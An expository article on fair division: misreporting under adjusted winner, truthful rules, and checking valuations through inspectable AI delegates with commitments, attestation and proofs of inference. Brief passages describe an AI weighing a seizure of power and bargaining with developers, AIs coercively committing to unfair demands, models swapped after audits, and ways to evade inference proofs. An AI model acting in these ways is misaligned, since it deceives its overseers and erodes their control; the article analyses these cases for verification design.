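# Checking claimants' preferences through transparent AI delegates as a remedy for misreporting in fair division

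## Why do claimants misreport what they value, and what would checking change?

Fair division is the study of how to share a resource among parties who want different parts of it. The resource might be land, the contents of a house after a divorce, hours on a shared computer or places on popular courses. Each party, called a *claimant*, is a person, group or AI system entitled to a share. The field dates to the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus's work in the 1940s. Much of the literature is called cake cutting because the standard example is a cake with different toppings.

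A claimant's *valuation* is how much it values each part of the resource, on a scale where the whole is worth 100 points. Every claimant has the same total, so wanting everything more intensely doesn't earn a larger share. A division is *proportional* if each of n claimants gets at least 1/n of the whole by its own valuation, which means at least 50 points when there are two. It is *envy-free* if no claimant values another's share above its own. With two claimants and nothing thrown away, a proportional division is always envy-free and vice versa, because a claimant who values its own share at 50 or more values the other share at 50 or less. A division is *efficient* if no other division is better for one claimant and worse for none. An efficient division can be unfair, since giving everything to one claimant is usually efficient.

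All of these tests use claimants' valuations, which are private, so a mediator sees only what claimants report. A *misreport* is a stated valuation that differs from the true one, and under many otherwise attractive rules a claimant can gain by misreporting.

### Ana, Ben and the adjusted winner rule

Ana and Ben have to divide two regions, X and Y, and can split either one. Ana values X at 70 and Y at 30. Ben values X at 40 and Y at 60.

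Steven Brams and Alan Taylor devised the *adjusted winner* rule for two-party disputes like this. Each side spreads 100 points over the items, and each item goes to whoever put more points on it. Then the side with the higher total hands over items, or fractions of them, until the two totals are equal. It starts with the item that has the lowest ratio of its own points to the other side's, since it then loses the fewest points in closing the gap. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) describes how people have proposed the rule for divorces, border conflicts and water disputes, and how New York University patented it. Applied after the fact to the agreement Israel and Egypt signed during Jimmy Carter's presidency, the rule produces a result very close to the actual terms.

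With honest reports, Ana wins X and has 70 points, and Ben wins Y and has 60. Ana is ahead, so she gives up part of X. If she keeps a fraction p of it, the totals match when

70p = 60 + 40(1 − p), so p = 100/110 ≈ 0.909.

Ana ends with 70 × 0.909 = 63.6 points, and Ben ends with 60 + 40 × 0.091 = 63.6. Both do much better than half, because each gets mostly what they like more.

Now suppose Ana reports 41 for X and 59 for Y. She still wins X, by 41 to 40, and Ben still wins Y, by 60 to 59. But on paper she now has only 41 points to Ben's 60, so Ben is the one who has to give something up. If he keeps a fraction q of Y,

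60q = 41 + 59(1 − q), so q = 100/119 ≈ 0.840.

Ben ends with 60 × 0.840 = 50.4 points. The rule chooses this division because Ana's announced total is also 50.4 (41 + 59 × 0.160). Ana gets all of X and 16% of Y, which by her true values is worth 70 + 30 × 0.160 = 74.8 points. She gains 11.2 points and Ben loses 13.2.

Adjusted winner compensates whoever seems to be behind, and Ana makes herself seem behind by understating how much she likes the region she would win anyway. Salame, Pacuit and Parikh (2005), in *Some Results on Adjusted Winner*, give an example of the same strategy from Brams and Taylor, in which two people divide two paintings and one gets about 83 points by lying instead of 75 by being honest. They also state Brams and Taylor's theorem that, with two items and whole-number points, the best lie is to report one point away from the other side's figure, in the direction of one's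 true value. Since Ben's figure is 40, Ana's best lie is 41.

### What Ana has to know

For the full gain Ana needs Ben's report almost exactly. The table holds Ben at an honest 40/60 and varies what Ana announces.

| Ana's report for X | Who gets what | Ana, true points | Ben, true points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (honest) | Ana 91% of X, Ben the rest | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| 60 | Ana X, Ben Y | 70.0 | 60.0 |
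| 50 | Ana X and 9% of Y, Ben the rest | 72.7 | 54.5 |
| 41 | Ana X and 16% of Y, Ben the rest | 74.8 | 50.4 |
| 39 | Ana 83% of Y, Ben the rest | 24.8 | 50.4 |

The last row shows the risk of misreporting. If Ana goes even one point below Ben's figure, she loses X altogether and falls to 24.8, far below what she would have received by being honest. Salame and colleagues conclude that honesty may not always be the best policy here but is the only safe one. If both sides lie based on bad guesses about each other, both can end up with a quarter of what they value.

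That is true, but the second row is more worrying for a designer than the last row is reassuring. Ana can make the cautious false report of 60 without knowing Ben's preferences precisely. She only has to be confident that he puts fewer than 60 points on X, and she already collects 6.4 of the possible 11.2 points, which is more than half.

If Ben is honest, he always gets at least 50 of his 100 points. Suppose both sides end with V announced points. The side that gave something up in the second step now holds only things it bid at least as much for as the other side did. So the other side values that holding at V or less, and its own share at V. Together these make up its 100 points, so V must be at least 50. Pacuit, Parikh and Salame prove this in a later version of *Some Results on Adjusted Winner*, and show that V is exactly 50 only when the two reports are identical. This is why Ana reports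 41/59. Her report is so close to Ben's 40/60 that both announced totals fall to almost 50, but only Ben's total matches what his share is really worth to him.

Ana's lie takes points from Ben, but the resulting division is still efficient, meaning neither of them could gain without the other losing. By the test in Aziz and colleagues, a division that splits at most one item is efficient exactly when the items can be ordered by the ratio of the two sides' true values and divided with a single cut. Ana's lie moves that cut from inside X to inside Y.

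Misreporting in practice often does more harm than that. Harvard Business School allocates places on its courses by a draft in which students report their preferences. Budish and Cantillon (2012), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, found that students could manipulate the draft in theory, did so in practice, and lost significant welfare as a result. An early version of the study, *Strategic Behavior in Multi-unit Assignment Problems*, reports that students overstate how much they want popular courses, which adds to the congestion, and that their incentive to do so does not fade as the number of students grows.

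AI systems acting for people may start out more honest than human claimants. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had language-model agents make decisions in simulated matching markets, such as school admissions. The agents reported preferences truthfully at substantially higher rates than human subjects had in comparable experiments. But their honesty did not match the incentives very well. One mechanism under which lying can never benefit an agent did not always produce more honest reports than another under which it sometimes can. If the honesty comes from training or habit and not from the mechanism, a principal who writes the agent's instructions can probably remove it.

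### Rules that make honesty pay

The usual response is to look for a *truthful rule*, meaning a division rule under which no claimant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2013), in *Truth, justice, and cake cutting*, insisted on this strong definition over a weaker one then current in the cake-cutting literature, which required only that no lie be guaranteed to benefit the liar. Cut-and-choose meets the weaker definition but not the strong one, as an example from Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong's *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal* shows. A cutter who values the whole cake evenly, and knows that the chooser wants only the leftmost quarter, can cut off that quarter and keep three-quarters of the cake. The strong definition seems right for claimants who may know a lot about one another.

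When regions are fixed in advance, a simple truthful rule is to split every region equally, whatever anyone reports. Nobody can gain by lying, and everyone gets exactly a proportional share. Ana and Ben each get 50 points, which is 13.6 fewer than they would get under adjusted winner with honest reports.

One compromise is another rule from Brams and Taylor, proportional allocation, which gives each side a fraction of every item equal to its share of the points placed on that item. Salame and colleagues describe its main advantage as discouraging one-sided lies. For Ana and Ben, it nearly removes the temptation to lie, since Ana's best whole-number lie, reporting 71 instead of 70, gains her less than a hundredth of a point. But each side now gets 54.5 points instead of 63.6. *Manipulation in the division problem for two players* (2011) studies Ana's situation more generally, where one side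 is honest and the other knows the honest side's preferences. It finds that the best lie hardly depends on the procedure, as long as the procedure meets a certain condition.

The problem is harder when claimants also report where the regions begin and end. A claimant's valuation of a strip of land is *piecewise-constant* if the strip divides into finitely many regions and every metre within a region is worth the same to her. Such valuations can approximate most natural ones as closely as one likes, but letting claimants report the boundaries allows them to lie in new ways. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a claimant who prefers the left half of the strip pretends to value all of it evenly. This merges two regions into one, and she gains if she knows that the rule will then give her the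 left-hand piece by default.

Chen and colleagues had asked whether any deterministic rule (one that always turns the same reports into the same division) could be truthful and fair for such valuations. Bu, Song and Tao (2021), in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, proved that no deterministic rule is both truthful and proportional for piecewise-constant valuations. This holds even with only two claimants, with claimants who want every part of the strip, and with rules that may leave land unallocated.

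The proof goes through six small cases, using the fact that under a truthful rule nobody can do better by copying someone else's report. The strip has four equal quarters, running from west to east. In the final case, Cara cares almost only about the westernmost quarter. Dan cares roughly equally about that quarter and the two eastern ones, and hardly at all about the second quarter from the west.

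Cara could claim to value the whole strip evenly. As shown in an earlier case, that claim would win her the western half against this Dan, including all of the quarter she wants. Her honest report must therefore win her nearly all of that quarter too.

Dan can get at most about one quarter of the strip from its eastern half. In another of the earlier cases, the same Cara faces a neighbour who wants only the eastern half, and the rule has to give the neighbour half of it, which is one quarter of the strip. If Dan's report won noticeably more of the east than this, the neighbour would submit the same report. One eastern quarter is a third of what Dan values, and proportionality entitles him to half. The missing sixth has to come from the westernmost quarter and would take up half of it. Cara already needs nearly all of that quarter, so no division gives both of them enough.

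Guaranteeing slightly less than a proportional share does not help. Bu and colleagues extend the result to rules that promise each claimant only 97.4% of a proportional share, which is 48.7 points out of 100 when there are two claimants. They leave open what happens at lower guarantees. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026) still cites the theorem as the limit on deterministic rules and uses randomization to get around it.

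Designers must therefore give up the guaranteed share, the guarantee that lying never helps, the freedom to report any valuation, or determinism. Restricting reports works in some settings. Bu and colleagues have a rule that is truthful and envy-free if everyone's value per metre only rises along the strip, or only falls, but if the rule must also be efficient, it cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of a proportional share. Tolerating some lies can also be reasonable. Bei, Tao and colleagues have an envy-free rule for two claimants under which a liar gets at most 4/3 of what it would get by reporting honestly.

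Budish and Cantillon's results suggest that insisting on a strictly truthful mechanism can leave participants worse off. Despite all the lying, students at Harvard did better under the draft than they would have under the standard truthful alternative, in which students take turns in a random order and each picks a whole set of courses from what is left.

### Checking the values instead

Everything so far assumes that nobody can tell whether Ana's reported 41 is true. If Ben or a mediator could check her values, her false report would fail, adjusted winner would use the true values of 70/30 and 40/60, and each side would get 63.6. The rule would no longer need to give claimants a reason to be honest, so a designer could choose it for fairness and efficiency alone. *Verification* here means any check, certain or fallible, of whether a reported valuation is true. Even a fallible check might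 make lying worse for Ana, on average, than telling the truth.

No one can examine Ana's preferences directly, so the proposals use AI systems, whose goals or instructions might be open to inspection. These proposals take roughly three forms.

One is the inspectable delegate. A *delegate* is an AI system that reports, bargains or holds resources on behalf of a claimant, its *principal*. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, mentions AIs that deploy "subagents that are bound to auditable instructions" as one way to make commitments credible. Ben would read the instructions of Ana's delegate before agreeing to a division. But both delegates have to be open to inspection. Ana's lie worked because she knew Ben's 40 and he did not know her 70, so if only Ben's delegate is open, she learns the number she needs to lie successfully. The Center also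 warns that if each AI locks in a demand for 60% of a resource before it can verify what the other has done, their commitments will be incompatible.

Another is the committed utility function, a written statement of what a system will pursue, with proof that it does pursue it. Dai (2008), in a mailing-list post titled *trade or merge?*, imagined two AIs that build a third to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions and then transfer their assets to it. Each of the original AIs needs to verify only once, during construction, that the new one will pursue the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. But the check doesn't show whether each side described its own values honestly when they agreed on the function, and Ana cheated by misreporting hers.

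The remaining form relies on *interpretability*, meaning methods for inferring what an AI system represents or aims at from its internal workings. This form is the easiest for the claimant, who doesn't have to write anything down or build a new system, but the hardest for the inspector, who has to find the 70 and the 30 inside a system that nobody designed to display them.

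## How would a division through inspectable delegates work, step by step?

Suppose Ana and Ben agree to divide X and Y through delegates that each of them may inspect. Each side works out what its principal values, writes that into a delegate, and commits to the delegate so that nobody can alter it later. The other side then reads the delegate, and the delegate's owner proves that it is the one now acting. Finally, the delegates settle on a division that binds both principals. Most of the recent technical progress has been on proving which delegate is acting, which doesn't prove what the delegate values.

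### Getting Ana's values into a delegate

With two regions, the delegate could be a file containing two numbers, 70 and 30. An AI system becomes useful when there are too many values to list. Twenty items make over a million possible bundles, and if some items are worth more together than apart, the values of single items don't determine what a bundle is worth. A delegate that has learned Ana's preferences from her answers or past choices can estimate the value of any bundle.

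The remaining steps are worth doing only if that estimate is right. The later checks compare the delegate with its published description, not with Ana's actual preferences, so a delegate with a wrong estimate will pass them all.

It also matters where the delegate stores the values. They can be in a table of numbers, in written instructions to a language model, or in the weights of a neural network, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Ben can read a table at a glance. He can also read instructions, although he has to trust that the model follows them, but weights are much harder to read.

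Dai later argued that two AIs building a joint successor might not need to write down their utility functions. They could isolate the part of each AI's network that scores outcomes, and the successor could maximise an average of the two scores. But Dai conceded that the AIs would probably still have to look inside the networks to agree on how much each score should count.

### Committing before looking

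A *cryptographic commitment* lets Ana fix her delegate without showing it yet. She runs the delegate's file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same fingerprint, so when she later shows the file, Ben can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that she hasn't changed anything. If the file contained only "70/30", Ben could fingerprint all 101 whole-number reports and see which one matches, so Ana adds a long random number to the file before hashing it.

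If Ben shows his delegate first, Ana can see his 40 and write 41 into hers. If they both publish fingerprints of their delegate files before either shows a file, she has to guess his number. That makes her best lie risky but does little to deter the cautious lie of reporting 60.

Simultaneous commitment also removes the race to commit first, which worried people on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this thinking took place around 2009. One contributor argued that if an AI can prove its code to another AI that cannot avoid receiving the proof, it should rewrite itself to demand an unfair share, then prove it has done so. The other AI must then accept or get nothing. Someone else replied that this works only against an AI that takes the demand as fixed and makes the best of it, since nobody has a reason to make such demands of an AI that reliably refuses them.

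### Reading the other side's program

Once both files are open, each delegate can base its behaviour on what the other's file contains. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this in 2004 under the name *program equilibrium*. In his model, players hand their decisions to programs that can read each other's source code.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player submits a one-line program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else, because any change makes the other program defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that programs that read each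 other can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player at least what it could secure alone, even if the players meet only once.

For Ana and Ben, if the other program matches, the program might apply adjusted winner, which would give them 63.6 points each. If it doesn't match, the program might fall back on an equal split, which would give them 50 each. But their delegates can't be exact copies because they hold different valuations, so the valuations have to go in a separate data file that the comparison skips. The comparison would catch a line in Ana's program telling it to find Ben's figure and report one point more, but it wouldn't catch a misreport of 41 entered directly in her data file.

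Exact matching is also brittle, because an extra comment or a renamed variable breaks it. So two programs that engineers wrote separately, with the same honest intentions, would defect against each other. Lin and colleagues describe a more tolerant program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots can cooperate, even though each needs a proof about the other, because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

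Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and so will cooperate itself, which makes P true. This reasoning can itself be proved in the system, so by the theorem P is provable, and both FairBots cooperate. Variable names don't matter, because the proof is about what the programs do.

FairBot still can't recognise every cooperative program. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will behave in a given way. A neural network is even harder to check, since it has no readable source code to reason about. Lin and colleagues therefore have agents write their strategies as ordinary code and use a language model to interpret the other side's code approximately. They report that this works in several simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents gather food together.

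An approximate reader can make mistakes, so its check is no longer a proof. This suggests putting the reporting and bargaining parts of Ana's delegate in a short program that Ben can read, and using a neural network only where she needs one to estimate values.

### Rebuilding a delegate while the other side watches

Ben has read a file, but he can't yet confirm that it belongs to the system that will bargain with him. Ana could show him one delegate and run another. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a version of this called fairwashing, in which a company passes an audit with an unbiased model and serves its users a biased one.

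Dai's joint successor avoids this problem because both AIs watch it being built. Tim Freeman described how an existing AI, A, could use the same idea to prove to another AI, B, that it runs certain code. A agrees to be replaced. Both AIs monitor the construction of a new machine that runs the code, and then A shuts down and gives the new machine all its resources. A contributor to *freaky fairness*, a 2009 LessWrong discussion, coined the name "secure joint construction" for the technology this would need. If B also shuts down and hands over its resources, the same process merges the two AIs.

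Dai conjectured that merging and reading each other's code are equally powerful, and other contributors worked through a simple formal version. In their merger game, each player names a joint plan and a fallback, and the joint plan goes ahead only if both players name the same one. In the source-code game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program. If joint plans can include random draws, both games support exactly the outcomes that give every player at least what it could guarantee itself alone.

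Many divisions meet that condition. If Ana and Ben could each secure 50 points without a deal, it allows both the honest division, with 63.6 each, and the one that Ana's lie produces, with 74.8 for her and 50.4 for him. Joint construction can enforce either. Dai accepted this and said the aim was to do without courts, not without bargaining.

Dai also acknowledged that the discussion assumed the necessary technology exists. That is a large assumption for AIs that want to rebuild themselves, but a smaller one for Ana and Ben because they don't have to. Their engineers could meet, install both delegates on one machine and watch it until the division is complete.

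### Proving identity at a distance

If nobody can watch the machine, special hardware can give some of the same assurance. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed-off part of a chip whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. In a process called *attestation*, the hardware also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and anyone can trace the signature back to the manufacturer (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Ben would compare the signed measurement with that of the delegate he inspected.

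Running language models this way reduces throughput only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a loss of 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100 chips, and less with larger workloads. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the method to a similar problem, proving that the model in use is the one that passed an audit. Its example is the operator of a self-driving car who needs to show a court which model was driving when an accident happened.

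Ben does have to trust the manufacturer. *Attestable Audits* suggests running everything on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose which to trust, but a break in any one of them could then leak the secrets. Ownership of the machine is a bigger problem here. According to noze's company blog post *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the guarantee. If Ana's delegate runs on her own hardware, she has the physical access to attempt such attacks, so a neutral data centre would be better.

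The alternative is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical proof that convinces the checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the model with a given fingerprint produced a given output from a given input. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. This would suit a division in which Ana lets a mediator inspect her delegate but doesn't want Ben to see it, because Ben could still confirm that he is dealing with the delegate the mediator approved.

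Until recently such proofs were too slow for bargaining. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites one earlier system that needed 150 seconds per token (roughly a word or part of a word) for an 8-billion-parameter model, and another that took up to 15 minutes for a whole run of a 13-billion-parameter model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), which compares published systems, now finds times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. The systems that report a baseline take between ten and a thousand times as long as running the model alone. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports 41 to 50 times for a system that proves whole replies.

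Other methods avoid proving every step. In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a computation. The checker then picks a random path back from the output to the input and recomputes only the values along it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also combines sampling with proofs for individual layers of the network, and was applied to a 70-billion-parameter model in a single run.

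Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large matrices by vectors. In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), the server does these multiplications, and the client checks them and does the rest. To check that a matrix M times a vector x equals y, the client can combine the rows of M at random, multiply the result by x, and see whether it equals the same combination of the entries of y. Combining only a few rows takes less computation but would usually miss a single wrong entry. *Maverick* therefore applies an error-correcting code, which spreads any one error over many positions so that even a small sample is likely to catch it.

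| Method | Largest model | Reported cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | 400 billion parameters | 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, about 21 seconds to check | By default, proves only one token |
| Sable (Solberg) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, 19 seconds to check | Would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs |
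| Maverick (Merbaum and colleagues) | 400 billion | Almost no extra work for the server | Weights must be public |
| Random paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | 7 billion | Milliseconds | Catches only models that behave quite differently |

These costs hardly matter for dividing land or an estate. Four thousand tokens is a fair amount of bargaining, and a proof of it costs a few cents. The cheaper methods may also suit inspectable delegates better than they suit commercial models, because the checker must be able to see the weights, and Ana has already shown Ben her delegate's.

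Since Ben has the weights, he could also run Ana's delegate himself if he has the hardware. But ordinary models give slightly different results on different machines, and as Solberg notes, one changed token changes everything after it. Solberg's system avoids this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the two versions have the same most likely next token only 86.3% of the time, so Ben has to inspect the whole-number version, which is the one that will act.

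### What such a proof leaves out

A proof of this kind covers a particular set of weights, a prompt and sometimes a random seed, and Ana can exploit anything it doesn't cover. If her valuation is in the delegate's instructions and she has committed only to the weights, she can run the approved model with new instructions. If she controls the random seed, she can rerun the delegate until it produces a reply she likes. Solberg's system takes the seed from a number that the client supplies, but FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. Solberg also points out that a reply that has been cut short still passes FlashProve's check. In a negotiation, "I accept, provided that Ben pays the survey costs" could become "I accept".

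Designers can close these gaps by committing to more. But even if they close them all, Ana's data file can still contain her false values, 41 and 59. The fingerprint will match, the attestation will be valid and the proof of inference will check out, yet her lie will work just as well as it would have without any checks. Ben will know for certain which program ran, but not whether the numbers it used are Ana's true values.

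When the values are stored in a network's weights, he may not even know what the numbers are, and he would need interpretability tools to find out. The sampling methods have another weakness here. Anchuri and colleagues designed theirs to detect when a provider substitutes a model that behaves very differently. A delegate that Ana has retrained slightly, so that it acts on 41 instead of 70, would behave almost identically on most inputs and might go undetected.

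### Arriving at a division

If the principals have agreed on a rule, this step is simple arithmetic. Otherwise, the delegates have to negotiate, and the result depends heavily on what happens if they fail to agree.

In January 2010 Dai proposed a scheme for representing a group of people. Each person gets an AI with that person's utility function. On a set date, a random draw will choose one of these AIs to take control of everything. Until then the AIs negotiate under a supervising process, with help enforcing their agreements.

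The random draw works well as a fallback for fair division because, with n claimants, a 1/n chance of getting the whole is worth 100/n points on average, which is exactly a proportional share. Any agreement that every delegate prefers to the draw therefore gives everyone more than a proportional share, at least by the values the delegates hold. Ana and Ben would each average 50 points from the draw, so both delegates would prefer 63.6. Lies can still affect the negotiation, though not the draw, and a commenter soon objected that people would program their AIs to want more than they did themselves.

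Delegates might also threaten one another with outcomes far worse than the draw. Dai suggested a floor under each utility function, so that a delegate would count anything worse than the draw as equal to it and threats would have no force. The floor has to apply to the average over the draw's possible results. If it applied to each result separately, Ana's delegate would count losing as worth 50 instead of 0, value the draw at 75, and turn down 63.6.

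A 2026 proposal on LessWrong deals with what delegates reveal while they talk, in bargains between AI developers and AI systems with different goals. In one example, an AI believes it has a 20% chance of seizing power and offers not to try in return for a share of the future. The developers know of defences that cut its chance to 5%. Neither side wants to disclose its information, because the other could use it and walk away. Under the proposal, each side puts a delegate it trusts into a sealed "negotiation box", the delegates talk freely, and only their conclusion comes out. The two sides then destroy the box and wipe the delegates' memories.

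The proposal includes the caveat that the conclusion can itself reveal secrets, and for Ana and Ben it reveals everything. If Ana puts a points on X, she keeps a fraction 100/(a + 40) of it under adjusted winner. Ben sees that she kept 0.909 and knows his own figure is 40, so he can work out that a = 100/0.909 − 40 = 70. The box still helps, because he learns this only after the division is final. With more items, he could usually infer less.

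*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well AI delegates bargain. In the study, 243 people in 81 groups of three traded coloured chips, whose values were private and differed from player to player. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap that the other two could accept or decline. Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each. An Advisor recommended a move that the player could change. A Coach commented on the move the player had planned. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player had no veto. All three used the same model, and players decided at every turn whether to use the help available.

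The researchers measured each group's gains from trade as a share of the largest possible gains. Groups without AI, from an earlier experiment with the same recruitment and pay, had reached 53.7%. Access to the Delegate added 8.4 percentage points, the Coach 2.6 and the Advisor 0.6. After correction for multiple comparisons, the Delegate's effect has a p-value of 0.10, so it is suggestive at best. In games where the Delegate was available, players who never used it to make an offer also gained 21.6% more than players in the groups without AI. That result is no more certain, but a plausible explanation is that the Delegates proposed larger and less even swaps than people tend to, which left the people who accepted them better off.

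The experimenters assigned the valuations and these delegates knew them exactly, which made their task easier. Nobody could inspect anyone else's delegate, so the experiment tests bargaining skill, not honesty. It still gives a rough idea of how much checking could add. Groups with the Delegate fell about 38% short of the largest possible gains, which the researchers calculated as if all valuations were public. Reliable knowledge of one another's values might recover some of that shortfall, though the limit of nine turns and the lack of free conversation probably account for part of it.

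### Making the division stick

In Dai's merger, the new machine can enforce the agreement because it already holds the assets. The risk comes during the transfer, when Ben might hand over his assets while Ana keeps hers. One contributor suggested transferring a little at a time, which reduces the possible loss but doesn't remove it. Dai preferred to program the joint machine so that if only one side transfers, the machine acts exactly as that side would have acted alone, and that side loses nothing by going first.

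This works for things a machine can control, such as computing time or digital accounts. For land, Ana and Ben would still need a registry, and a court that treats their delegates' agreement as a contract. The negotiation-box proposal also recommends escrow and a long record of kept promises, on the grounds that human institutions have often broken their word when the stakes were high.

The delegate's decision also has to bind its own principal. If Ana can change an offer before it goes out, the delegate is only an adviser, and Ben can't be sure what she will offer by inspecting it. In the chip-trading experiment, players who asked the Advisor for an offer sent it unchanged only 70.6% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues asked which kind of help people would choose if they played again, 107 picked the Advisor and 47 the Delegate, and many of those who chose the Advisor mentioned trust and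 control. Division through inspectable delegates would require people to use a Delegate, which most of these players didn't choose, and to show it to the other side.

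## If values could be checked perfectly, would truthful rules be unnecessary?

If a mediator could learn every claimant's valuation without error, Ana and Ben would not need a truthful rule, provided that the check was compulsory, covered everything they declared and applied to both of them. Incentives matter again if a claimant can refuse the check or if only one side can be checked, and a flawless check of one side can even be worse than no check.

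### The constraint that drops out

A division rule is *incentive compatible* if no claimant, whatever its true valuation, would expect to do better if the rule used a different valuation for it. This expectation is an average over the valuations the other claimants might have, so the condition is weaker than truthfulness, which rules out profitable lies whatever the others report.

For Ana, the condition is one inequality for each pair of a true figure for X and a false one. Without a check, the designer has to satisfy all of them, which is 10,100 inequalities if figures are whole numbers from 0 to 100. Adjusted winner fails the one for a true figure of 70 and a false figure of 41, at least if Ana is sure that Ben's figure is 40. She gets 63.6 points if she reports 70 and 74.8 if she reports 41. With a flawless check, the inequality is still false, and Ana would still like the mediator to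 treat her figure as 41. But she can't make that happen, so the designer can ignore the inequality.

One rule that then becomes usable is *maximum Nash welfare*, which picks the division with the largest product of the claimants' values. One small value makes the whole product small, so the rule avoids leaving anyone with very little. Bei and colleagues explain that the rule is envy-free, proportional and efficient for divisible resources.

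The rule gives Ana all of X and Ben all of Y, for a product of 70 × 60 = 4,200. Adjusted winner gives each of them 63.6, for a product of about 4,050. Bei and colleagues use a test to confirm that a division has the highest possible product. They divide each claimant's value for a region by that claimant's value for everything he or she receives, and only a claimant with the highest ratio may hold any of that region. Ana has the highest ratio for X (70/70 = 1, compared with Ben's 40/60 = 0.67) and Ben has the highest for Y (60/60 = 1, compared with Ana's 30/70 = 0.43), so this division passes.

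The rule isn't truthful. If Ana reports 41 for X, she gets all of X and 15% of Y, which is worth 74.6 points to her and leaves Ben with 50.8. But her cautious lie of 60 now gains nothing, because every figure from 50 up produces the same division. To gain, she has to report a figure between 40 and 50, which takes much better knowledge of Ben. Ben has more to gain than she does. If he knows her figures and puts only 31 on Y, he ends with 71.0 points instead of 60. Bei and colleagues prove that a lie can at most double what a claimant gets, but this limit does little to protect the other claimant.

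They also study a truthful relative of this rule, designed by Richard Cole and colleagues. It starts from the Nash division and then discards part of each share. Ben gets 60 points with Ana present and would get 100 without her, so Ana keeps 60/100 of X, worth 42 points. By the same calculation, Ben keeps 70/100 of Y, also worth 42. What Ana keeps is always worth the value of her full Nash share times the value of Ben's, divided by 100. The Nash division maximises that product, so she cannot gain by lying. Making the rule truthful wastes 40% of X and 30% of Y in this example.

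| Rule | Ana | Ben | Truthful for fixed regions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash division with deductions | 42.0 | 42.0 | Yes |
| Equal split of each region | 50.0 | 50.0 | Yes |
| Adjusted winner | 63.6 | 63.6 | No |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 70.0 | 60.0 | No |

With a flawless check the last column stops mattering, and both claimants can have at least 10 points more than under either truthful rule.

### Does the check have to be compulsory?

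A mediator may have no power to make Ana open her delegate. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each gave an argument suggesting that the mediator may not need this power. If people can prove the truth, and everyone knows they can, then others can infer from their silence that they are hiding something. Economists call this *unraveling*.

Suppose everyone knows that Ben values X at 40 points, and Ana's value for X is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 100. She can prove her value or stay silent. Under adjusted winner, she keeps more of X the lower the mediator thinks her value is. If the mediator assumes that silence means the average value, 80, Ana does better by proving any value below 80. Silence then implies a value between 80 and 100, with an average of 90, so she does better by proving any value below 90. The same reasoning repeats until the mediator can treat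 silence as a value of 100. Ana, whose actual value is 70, would get 50 points by staying silent and 63.6 by opening her delegate to inspection.

The argument needs a worst-case valuation that no claimant wants to be mistaken for. *Certifiable Pre‐Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez, 2014) gives general conditions for full disclosure. One sufficient condition is that there is no ring of valuations in which each claimant would rather pass for the next. With such a ring, whatever the mediator assumes about silent claimants, some silent claimant will prefer that assumption to the truth.

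The cost of disclosure can also keep claimants silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that unraveling can fail only if proving the truth would leave someone worse off, after costs, than being taken for the worst case. With a fixed cost, this is always true of someone, because a claimant very close to the worst case gains almost nothing by proving it. If inspection cost Ana 3 points, she would stay silent with any figure above about 88. The mediator can also infer less from silence when some claimants have nothing to show. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the older result that a silent claimant can then pass for an uninformed one. While many people still have no inspectable delegate, Ana could claim to be one of them.

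Unraveling also depends on the response adjusting in small steps. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, describe a seller whose product has a quality anywhere from 0 to 1. A buyer will take the profitable bundle only if she expects a quality of at least 0.75. The seller can choose to prove only that the quality is above 0.5. The average quality above 0.5 is 0.75, so she buys the bundle whether the actual quality is 0.55 or 0.95. If Ana and Ben couldn't split regions, many valuations would lead to the same division, and Ana could be similarly vague.

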